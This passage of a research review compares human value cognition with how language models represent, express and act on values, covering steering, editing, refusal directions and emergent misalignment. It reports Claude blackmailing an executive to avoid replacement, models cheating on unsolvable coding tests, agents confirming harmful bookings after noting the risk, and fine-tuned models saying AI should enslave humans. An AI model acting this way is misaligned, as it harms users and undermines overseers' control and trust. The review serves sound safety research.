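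Steering with directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas increased agreement with the values in all five other languages. But agreement before steering varied by language. Mistral-7B's average score was about 64 out of 100 in Chinese and 91 in Russian. Llama-3.1-8B supported the values notably less in Arabic, while the Qwen models were more consistent. Languages can therefore share a direction for a value even though the model judges the same case differently in each.

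This transfer does not prove that each value has its own shared direction. The directions for integrity and patriotism may both partly represent unselfishness, because the alternative is always the selfish or short-sighted option. Researchers could separate them with dilemmas in which integrity conflicts with patriotism, such as whether to report wrongdoing by one's own army.

Other studies find that moral judgements vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared 13 models in six languages and found that their judgements diverged substantially, while the reasoning behind them was more alike. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' scores on moral foundations differed between languages, and that models did not simply apply English norms in every language.

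Poor translation is probably not the whole explanation for such differences. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used a language model to translate about 50,000 social media posts into Polish. Classifiers detected moral content almost as well in the translations as in the originals, with AUC differing by 0.01 to 0.02. Slang and culturally loaded expressions translated less well, and languages further from English than Polish is might lose more.

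Trying to change a model's values with a direction found in one language may shift its answers in many languages, but the same adjustment could leave its answers supporting a value strongly in Russian and weakly in Arabic.

### Do questionnaires measure values?

Many of these experiments rely on questionnaires or rating scales. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for instance, tests value directions on a questionnaire in several languages. But the results can depend on how researchers ask. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B agreed almost completely with actions that upheld Chinese values, but when it had to choose between two actions, it gave the ones that upheld those values a probability of only about 63%.

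*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaires with a test closer to ordinary use. The test used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five prewritten answers. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values many of the answers express. The researchers calculated the probability each of eight models assigned to each answer, and used these probabilities to rank the ten Schwartz values for each model.

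Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. Their correlations with the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten answers were only 0.31 and 0.28. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the prewritten answers they identified with, so the two methods measure related things. But the probability of a prewritten answer is an indirect measure of what a model would write on its own.

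One reason for the mismatch may be that models recognise what a questionnaire measures. Given a definition of a value or personality trait, they were good at identifying the questionnaire items that measured it, but close to chance at identifying the answers to everyday questions that reflected it. Song and colleagues then reworded the questionnaires to make their subjects less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, the intended traits explained 24% of the variation in models' responses after the rewording, down from 49%. On the values questionnaire, the share explained fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

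Post-training seems to strengthen this effect. In four pairs of models, it raised the share explained by the intended values from 42% to 61% with the original wording, but made no difference with the disguised wording. A model may therefore answer a questionnaire by identifying the value being tested and giving the answer people approve of. It needs the value concept to do this, so Yu and colleagues' steering experiments are still evidence about concepts, but they are much weaker evidence that steering changes what a model will do.

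The problem could be that researchers are using human categories that do not suit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with traits derived from how models behave. The models' descriptions of themselves still did not match their behaviour, except on wordiness.

More specific questions sometimes predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards particular tasks, then gave them the tasks in the same conversation. For risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), the answers predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40, similar to that in people. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. On a test of implicit bias, models that reported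 stronger intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between models' answers about sycophancy and their behaviour collapsed. In a shared conversation, the answers may have predicted behaviour only because the models could still read them. An evaluator who asks a model in one conversation whether it will stand up to a user therefore learns little about whether it will do so in another.

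## Whether models separate recognising a value from acting on it

The third prediction is that recognising a value and acting on it can come apart in a model, as they did in patient EVR after his frontal damage. Inconsistency between one conversation and another is not enough to establish this. A model with EVR's problem would have to meet stricter conditions:

- It recognises the harm in the same case in which it acts badly.
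- The recognition is present while it acts, not only when someone asks.
- Changing its judgement has little effect on its conduct, and changing its conduct has little effect on its judgement.

### Agents that recognise a harm and cause it

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) describes two gaps that match the distinction between value concepts, judgements and dispositions. An agent may know about a risk in general but miss it in a particular case, or identify the risk and go ahead anyway. The paper also reports that adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4's pass rate on tests of safe behaviour from 18.6% to 49.1%, so some of the failures occurred because the agent did not use knowledge it had.

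In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents that operate ordinary software. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Another records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent can recognise the risk only by combining the two pages.

Without reasoning first, general-purpose models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs. With reasoning, they took it in 17.5% to 51.9%. They completed at least 91.8% of matching tasks in which the action was safe. The researchers then showed some of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the safe ones. They answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of the harmful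 actions they had previously taken.

That question is easier than the task, because the model sees all the pages at once. The researchers therefore also paused DeepSeek-V4.1 just before the final click and asked it whether to go ahead. It said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact that should have warned it was in the booking site's own records, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read several screens earlier. So part of the gap is a failure to recall a fact at the right moment, which was not EVR's problem.

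Poor recall does not explain every case. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs of a later DeepSeek version, the model stated the conflict in its written reasoning before going ahead. One agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the scan. These runs come closest to meeting the first two conditions, though written reasoning may not reflect what causes an action.

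The gap is not inevitable. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, although in three of the five set-ups this was partly because they left many safe tasks undone. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports that agents generally act more safely when their reasoning explicitly evaluates a risk.

The gap is also not specific to values. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with budget limits, such as a maximum price for a tour, DeepSeek-V4.1 with reasoning broke 92.6% of the budget limits and 52.6% of the matching safety limits. EVR's failures were not specifically moral either.

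### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusing a request is a simple action that researchers can compare with judging the request harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. The most informative requests were those that a model handled wrongly, such as a harmless request that it refused. The activation for a refused harmless request was closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

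The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Steering a harmless request along either direction made the model refuse it, so they used another test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

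This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgement. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction changed the answer to "No" when the request was dangerous and the correct answer was "Certainly". A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary, objected that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may only produce words of refusal. If so, they have shown that judging harm is separate from producing those words, but not that it is separate from deciding to refuse.

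Other results fit the human pattern better. Harmfulness directions varied more between kinds of risk than refusal directions did, as one would expect if recognition uses detailed concepts and refusal is a general response. Further training that changed which requests a model accepted had little effect on whether it internally represented them as harmful.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same two directions, one for recognition and one for refusal, in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32, in the middle of the model where a hub might be, and nearly at right angles in late layers. When the researchers trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests, the directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

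### From judgement to choice

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked beyond refusal, which is a narrow kind of conduct, to choices between actions in a simulated workplace. The software there allows some actions that the rules forbid, such as sharing data without consent. Three models each labelled proposed actions ALLOW or BLOCK and, separately, chose what to do next. Qwen3-32B labelled the forbidden action BLOCK but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test cases, Mistral Small in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

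Much of the safety information was still present when the model chose, which is evidence against the explanation that the information had been lost by then. The researchers trained a probe on activations from the labelling task and applied it to activations from the choosing task, where its AUC at the best layer was between 0.76 and 0.88.

They then had the models write BLOCK before choosing an action. Just before that label, they added a direction that pushed the judgement further towards BLOCK. This strongly affected the judgement, but its effect on the later choice was indistinguishable from that of a random push. Adding a direction computed from the choice, just before the models made it, did reduce their preference for the forbidden action.

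The researchers designed the second direction to change the score they were measuring, so one would expect it to work better. Even so, it moved the score by only 0.04 to 0.21, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 would halve the forbidden action's score relative to the alternatives. The comparison with a random push is more informative, but it is also limited because every run contained the word BLOCK, which removed the most obvious way for a judgement to affect a choice.

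When the researchers let Mistral's label vary, a switch between ALLOW and BLOCK strongly changed the model's choice. When they supplied a BLOCK label themselves, it strongly affected all three models. A written judgement can therefore influence what a model does even when the activations that produced the judgement have little further effect.

### Do two directions mean two mechanisms?

Much of this evidence relies on directions, and a model can have two directions without two mechanisms. Suppose a network computes a single harmfulness score, *s*. It writes the score as (*s*, 0) at the end of the request and copies it to the end of the prompt as (0, *s*). A researcher would find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles even though both carry the same score.

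Two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects in real models. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed directions for six emotions in three models, once from stories and once from pictures. The two directions for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet when a model was processing a picture of a face, adding the story direction changed its reading of the expression about as much as adding the picture direction did. The cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence that they involve separate mechanisms.

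Overlap between directions can also mislead. Chen and colleagues compared the set of directions that controls judgement with the set that controls action. The two sets overlapped most in a late layer of Gemma, where the action direction had almost no effect.

Requests that a model handles wrongly are better evidence of separation than the angle between its harmfulness and refusal directions. If a request scores low on harmfulness and high on refusal, the refusal score cannot simply be a copy of the harmfulness score. But both could still be stages of one pathway, with refusal depending on harmfulness and on other things, such as alarming vocabulary. This would explain why steering along the harmfulness direction causes refusal. It also resembles the human model, in which frontal regions need information from the anterior temporal lobes to evaluate an action.

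The best evidence that recognising a value and acting on it are separable would be a double dissociation, in which some ablations impair only the model's actions and others impair only its judgements. The experiments by Chen and colleagues do not show this, partly because their action directions also affected judgements, by amounts that varied with the model and layer.

Probes can also exaggerate what a model recognises. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas the share of hazards identified also depends on how readily the model flags cases as hazardous. The probe had also learned from labelled examples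 which differences mattered, and the model may never have learned to use them.

### Values with and without instructions

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares two ways models express values. Intrinsic values appear in a model's answers without any instruction, while prompted values appear because a prompt tells the model to express them. Models answered 26,334 real user questions, both with no instruction and with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. Subtracting the average activations of the two groups gave an intrinsic and a prompted direction for each value.

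Suppose the intrinsic direction for security is (0.8, 0.6) and the prompted one is (0.8, −0.6). They share the first number and differ in the second. The researchers found the equivalent shared and unique parts in real models and looked for MLP neurons that write along each part.

The shared part looks most like a value concept. Many of its neurons responded to broad ideas, such as institutional risk for security. Amplifying the shared neurons often increased a value's expression more than amplifying the unique ones did. The shared parts for the ten values also roughly reproduced the arrangement in Schwartz's theory, whereas the differences between intrinsic and prompted directions did not.

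The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with each whole direction, and then with what was left after they removed its overlap with the other. The average gains across five languages were:

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

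Without the overlap, the prompted direction kept most of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect on free-form answers. One possible reason is that part of the direction represents following the prompt, which may matter more when the model has to pick from fixed options.

In a further test that supports this, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding their average made models follow instructions more closely in general, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations. Adding the part unique to intrinsic values made the wording of answers more varied.

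The general direction for following instructions resembles the control signal in controlled semantic cognition, because it is much the same whatever the value. But separating a value from compliance differs from separating recognition of a value from action on it, and most of the tests involved opinions or advice. One exception used text-based games that score players on power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering towards power raised both scores and steering towards benevolence lowered them, so these directions can affect choices as well as opinions.

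### Is there a valence spoke?

In people, damage to the valence spoke could explain why someone knows a norm but is not moved by it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They used the stories to compute a direction in the model for each emotion. The directions differed mainly along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and the emotions' positions on it had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings.

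These directions act like a valence spoke only if they change what the model chooses, not just how it sounds. Many experiments test only how it sounds. For example, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along an axis from joy to anger changed the emotional tone of text, and that steering towards anger made the text incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the expected effects in nine models, but measures them in activations.

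Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between 64 activities in pairs and summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the words for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile" added.

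Pushing the model along these directions also changed its behaviour. In one test, an AI system learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. A small push towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and a small push towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. In tests using programming tasks with no legitimate solution, the model cheated in about 5% of runs after a strong push away from desperation and about 70% after a strong push towards it. In one example of cheating after a push towards desperation, the transcript showed no clear sign of emotion.

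Valence alone does not explain these results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model's output then contained few moral reservations. This loosely resembles the loss of bodily warnings described by the somatic marker hypothesis, although the model has no body.

The directions also seem more like concepts than a separate valence spoke. The researchers computed them from stories about characters, and the same directions become active whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The representation of desperation that helps Claude understand a story can therefore also change what Claude does. In this respect, recognition and action are less separate in the model than the human theory suggests.

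Post-training may instead do part of what a valence spoke would do. The model rated harmful and unsafe activities lower after post-training, but its preferences were otherwise very similar to those it had before.

### Where the likeness to patients fails

EVR's interview answers were clearly separate from his conduct in life, but a model's descriptions of conduct and its conduct are both text produced by one network. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that six models' stated values matched their actions poorly, but the models generated those actions as text too. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses dialogue that models write for 4,941 scenarios, and finds that a mismatch remains even when they reason explicitly about values first. These gaps may only show that models' answers change with the wording of the question.

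The agents that booked unsafe sessions provide better evidence, because the researchers checked a server's record of what each agent had confirmed. But the same weights produced both the answer "stop" and the click, and unlike EVR, these models were undamaged. Healthy people also break norms they know, so a gap between knowledge and conduct does not require separate systems.

Models also respond to warnings more than EVR did, at least when the user gives the warning. DeepSeek models took the harmful action in 7.4% to 58.3% of runs when a warning appeared in an email on the screen, but in 0.9% to 17.0% when the user included the same sentence in the instructions.

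## Changing values by changing weights

Steering along moral directions changes a model's behaviour only while someone applies it. To make a lasting change, a developer has to alter the weights. A small, precise edit is possible only if the value depends on a part of the network that the developer can find. Researchers first tried such edits on facts, which are easier to check than values.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

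Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that recalls facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its activations.
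2. In the noisy run, they add random noise to the tokens of the name, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

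They tested this conclusion by editing one such layer, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats part of the layer as a lookup table: a pattern that stands for the subject goes in as a key, and a pattern that stands for the subject's properties comes out. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the layer turns it into (3, 0), which favours "Seattle". An editor who wants the model to answer "Paris" needs the output (0, 3), so the correction is (−3, 3). In this simplified version, ROME adds the correction in proportion to how far a key overlaps with (1, 0):

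| Key | Overlap | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 0) | 1 | (−3, 3) |
| A similar subject, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (−2.4, 2.4) |
| An unrelated subject, (0, 1) | 0 | None |

The real method also accounts for overlaps that are common in ordinary text, which reduces the effect on other subjects. But the example shows the basic difficulty, which is that an edit applies to a rewording only if the rewording produces a similar key, and leaves another subject unaffected only if that subject produces a different one.

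### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME worked well in its first tests, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

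Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work best where the trace was strongest, which is where they should work best if an edit works by replacing what a layer stores. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the trace for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

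This is partly because there was little variation left to explain. ROME averaged more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. In all these cases, the trace never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layer 18 contributes. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. The finding is compatible with causal tracing, which looks for where a model carries information, not where an editor can best change it. But a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. The same applies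 to values. If changing layer 12 makes a model more honest, its honesty before the edit may still have depended on other layers.

### Four tests of an edit

Suppose a developer edits a coding agent so that it reports its failed tests. A reliable edit has to meet four criteria:

- It works, so the agent reports the failure in the case used for the edit.
- It generalises to other wordings, languages and tasks.
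- It spares the rest, so the agent still writes good code and does not report failures that never happened.
- It lasts through later edits and further training.

Even for facts, the usual tests exaggerated how often edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers to questions such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

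Much of the gap came from two practices in earlier tests. Testers supplied the correct preceding words as the model produced its answer, so a model that got "Horacio" wrong could still earn credit for producing "Coppola" next. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell further, to about 10%.

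Side effects are harder to measure because an edit could affect almost anything. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tests facts at controlled distances in meaning from the edited one, and adds a constraint that limits how far a change spreads. The constraint made edits more specific without making them less effective. A similar test would suit values, where the concepts closest in meaning matter most, because an edit to a model's honesty is more likely to change its tact or loyalty than its knowledge of the capital of France.

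### Editing moral judgements

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, applied fact-editing methods to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. Each of their 1,200 or so main cases links a specific action to a judgement and replaces that judgement with an unusual one. In one example, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They compared ROME with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. A score of 1 means that the model always gave the new judgement:

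| Test | ROME | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same action, different verb | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Action reworded | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral reasoning across more of their weights than they do factual knowledge. The table is weak evidence for this, because ROME takes its key from the wording of the action. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam", so the edit may not affect the reworded action. Tests of fact editing often avoid this problem by keeping the subject's name in every rewording. The fairest comparison is with the rewordings that change the verb, and ROME did fairly well on those.

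Judgements about similar actions hardly changed, though Ripa and Davies consider their test of this limited. The edits also provide little evidence about approval or disapproval, since a cheat can be both dishonest and creative.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much broader effects. They edited either a model's judgement of an act or its choice in a situation, such as whether to give teammates credit for a group project. The edits usually worked in the target situation, and a single edit could also shift the model's answers across many other moral scenarios, making its judgements better or worse depending on the edit. General abilities barely changed. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 62.2% before editing and 61.0% to 62.0% afterwards.

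One would expect this combination if moral judgements share a representation that general knowledge depends on much less. A simpler explanation is that the edit made one answer, such as "wrong", more likely everywhere. The scenarios' correct answers were balanced, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. This bias could explain some falls in accuracy, but not a rise in a model that already scored above 50%.

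The two studies therefore disagree about how far a moral edit spreads. Ripa and Davies changed the word that completes a phrase in a model trained only to predict text. Huang and colleagues changed answers to moral questions in models trained to follow instructions, and those questions share a format that may give them overlapping keys. Neither study establishes how such edits affect conduct, because even the "behaviour" edits changed only a model's description of what it would do.

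### Copying refusal from one model to another

Researchers can test localisation by transplanting weights between models, without first finding a direction or a key. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models with the same architecture, where only one model in each pair had received safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

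Their largest test used two 28-layer models and 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. The MLP weights also had the larger effect in every smaller test. This may be partly because MLP layers in this architecture contain about seven times as many weights as attention layers.

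Copying the MLP weights also caused unwanted refusals. The hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, though the researchers had picked requests likely to trigger refusals. Copying the MLP layers to make a model safer would therefore fail the test of leaving its other behavior unchanged.

The evidence that the middle layers play a special role is weaker. The researchers divided the MLP layers into seven blocks of four. Layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals of any block, but only 13 of the 100, and layers 20 to 23 restored 11. Copying five complete layers from the start, middle or end of the model restored 8 refusals in each case. Someone using the hub-and-spoke theory to choose a block might well have picked layers 8 to 11, and would have recovered about an eighth of the refusals.

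The researchers then added blocks one at a time, choosing at each step the one that produced the most refusals:

| MLP layers added, in order | Refusals when copied alone | Change when added to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 13 | +13 |
| 16–19 | 4 to 7 | +16 |
| 20–23 | 11 | +13 |
| 24–27 | 7 | +10 |
| 4–7 | 8 | +2 |
| 12–15 | 4 to 7 | +10 |
| 0–3 | 4 to 7 | −3 |

A block's effect alone poorly predicted its effect in combination. Layers 16 to 19 had little effect by themselves but added 16 refusals to those from layers 8 to 11. The final drop, from 64 refusals to 61, is small enough to be chance, but adding a block also reduced refusals at some point in five of six smaller runs.

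The other pair of models is a clearer example of blocks working together. On one set of 30 harmful requests, copying its eight blocks one at a time produced three refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21.

A threshold could explain this. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 1, and each of eight blocks contributes 0.15. One block alone has no visible effect, but all eight give 1.2, so the model refuses. Removing one block leaves 1.05 and the model still refuses, but removing two leaves 0.9 and it no longer does. An editor who tested the blocks by copying or removing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

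A threshold cannot explain why adding a safety-trained block sometimes reduces refusals. That may happen because safety training adjusts the layers to one another. A block trained on the output of other safety-trained layers may process the different output it receives in a hybrid incorrectly.

An editor therefore can't rank parts of a model by their separate effects and change the top few. The editor needs to test the exact combination on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and test it again if other weights change. These results come from only two pairs of models and from requests on which the models in each pair disagreed, so the proportions may differ for ordinary requests.

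### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, but the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice.

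In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad change. The change therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, which the model had to infer from the situation. This suggests that the training acted on something more general than programming habits.

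Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that more general property. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and found that several features had become more active. The most influential one normally responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them.

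Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found something similar in a smaller open model. They computed a direction from one misaligned version of the model. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in versions trained on different kinds of harmful advice, so training on different narrow topics had apparently changed the model in a similar way.

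The results fit the idea of a shared representation in which a bad programmer's conduct lies close to that of other bad characters. They also fit the finding that Claude uses the same representation of desperation to understand characters and to guide its own choices. This is a problem for anyone trying to delete the harmful part of a model, because if the model uses the same feature to understand a villain and to behave like one, removing the feature may damage its understanding of fiction.

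The shared representation does not explain everything, because most of the answers from Betley and colleagues' model were still acceptable. The training therefore changed how often the model behaved badly without replacing its character. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with only a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that the original dispositions were still available. For the same reason, a developer who improves a model's conduct with a small amount of training can't assume that the improvement will last.

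### Spreading refusal through the network

Safety behaviour in some open models is fragile because it is so concentrated. Two groups have tried to fix this by training models to refuse in more than one way.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrowed a principle from engineering: when part of a safety system fails, the system should stop, as a lift does when its cable breaks. Their training repeats three steps up to ten times:

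1. Find a direction on which the model's refusals currently depend.
2. Block that direction, along with all those found earlier, while the model reads harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

Since the model can't use the blocked directions during training, it has to learn another way to refuse. Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion weights against six kinds of prompt designed to get round refusals. Under the new method, these prompts succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% under four other defences, though the difference from the best of those was not statistically significant. The new method also left models more useful than the other defences did. They complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, against 70.5% to 77.8% under the other defences and about 95%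 with no added defence.

The researchers also tested whether the extra ways of refusing in Llama-3-8B were real. When they removed all ten directions from the trained model, it answered only 1% of harmful requests. A control version did not develop this redundancy. Its training blocked only the latest direction each time, so it could reuse directions it had learned earlier. Several of the later directions were hardly active during ordinary refusals, so the redundancy may come partly from mechanisms that directions do not capture.

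*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with neurons. During fine-tuning, a simple classifier at each layer picks out the 5% of neurons that best indicate a harmful request. The method switches these neurons off and trains the model to refuse without them. It repeats the selection every 200 training steps because other neurons take over their role. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 0.81–0.89 to 0.02–0.04. Accuracy on the tasks the models were learning fell by 0.01 to 0.07.

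Selecting the neurons only once, instead of repeatedly, raised the strongest attack's success rate from 0.04 to 0.29 in the model tested. A map of where safety behaviour is located in a model can therefore become outdated during training.

The classifier selects neurons that indicate harm, so its selection is tied more closely to recognising harm than to refusing. If the trained model still refuses selectively without these neurons, other neurons must also carry enough information to recognise harm. The method may therefore make both recognition and refusal more redundant.

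### Giving knowledge a fixed place

A developer can decide before training where knowledge will go, instead of searching for it afterward. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. Training uses gradients to calculate how to adjust each weight. For examples on a chosen topic, their method blocks some of these adjustments so that the model learns the topic mainly in a designated part of the network. The developer can later delete that part.

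Routing knowledge to one part of a model in this way also brings related knowledge there. In one experiment, the researchers confined what the model learned from the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. The model also came to use that number for the names of Californian cities and other US states, although nobody had routed them there. This helps when labels are incomplete, because what the model learns from unlabelled text on a topic may still end up in the right place. It also means that deleting the number could affect what the model knows about Oregon as well as California.

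Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining that knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did when a standard method had suppressed the knowledge after training. Planned localisation therefore withstood further training much better than later suppression did.

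These experiments concern topics, and values may be harder to separate. A developer could route examples of cruel conduct to a removable part of the model, but those examples would also teach the model the concept of cruelty, which it needs to recognise harmful requests. The developer would have to isolate the tendency to act cruelly in that part while leaving the concept elsewhere, and emergent misalignment suggests that ordinary training does not separate the two.

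### Blurring and redundancy

The fourth prediction was that damage would blur many related concepts, starting with the most specific distinctions, rather than cleanly delete one. Edits and fine-tuning are imperfect tests of this because they are targeted. The evidence supports the part about related concepts. A single moral edit shifted judgements in other scenarios, training on insecure code changed conduct in general, and knowledge about California drew in related concepts. None of these studies tested whether specific distinctions fail before general ones. Gradient routing shows that a developer who prepares for it can delete a concept fairly cleanly, so whether concepts blur in a transformer depends on how it learned.

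The evidence is weaker for the fifth prediction, that partial damage does little because the hub is redundant. Refusal draws on many layers, as the theory predicts, but in some models it still fails after slight damage. A behaviour can use much of a network and still have no backup if one part fails. Coalson and Hong had to train redundancy into their models.

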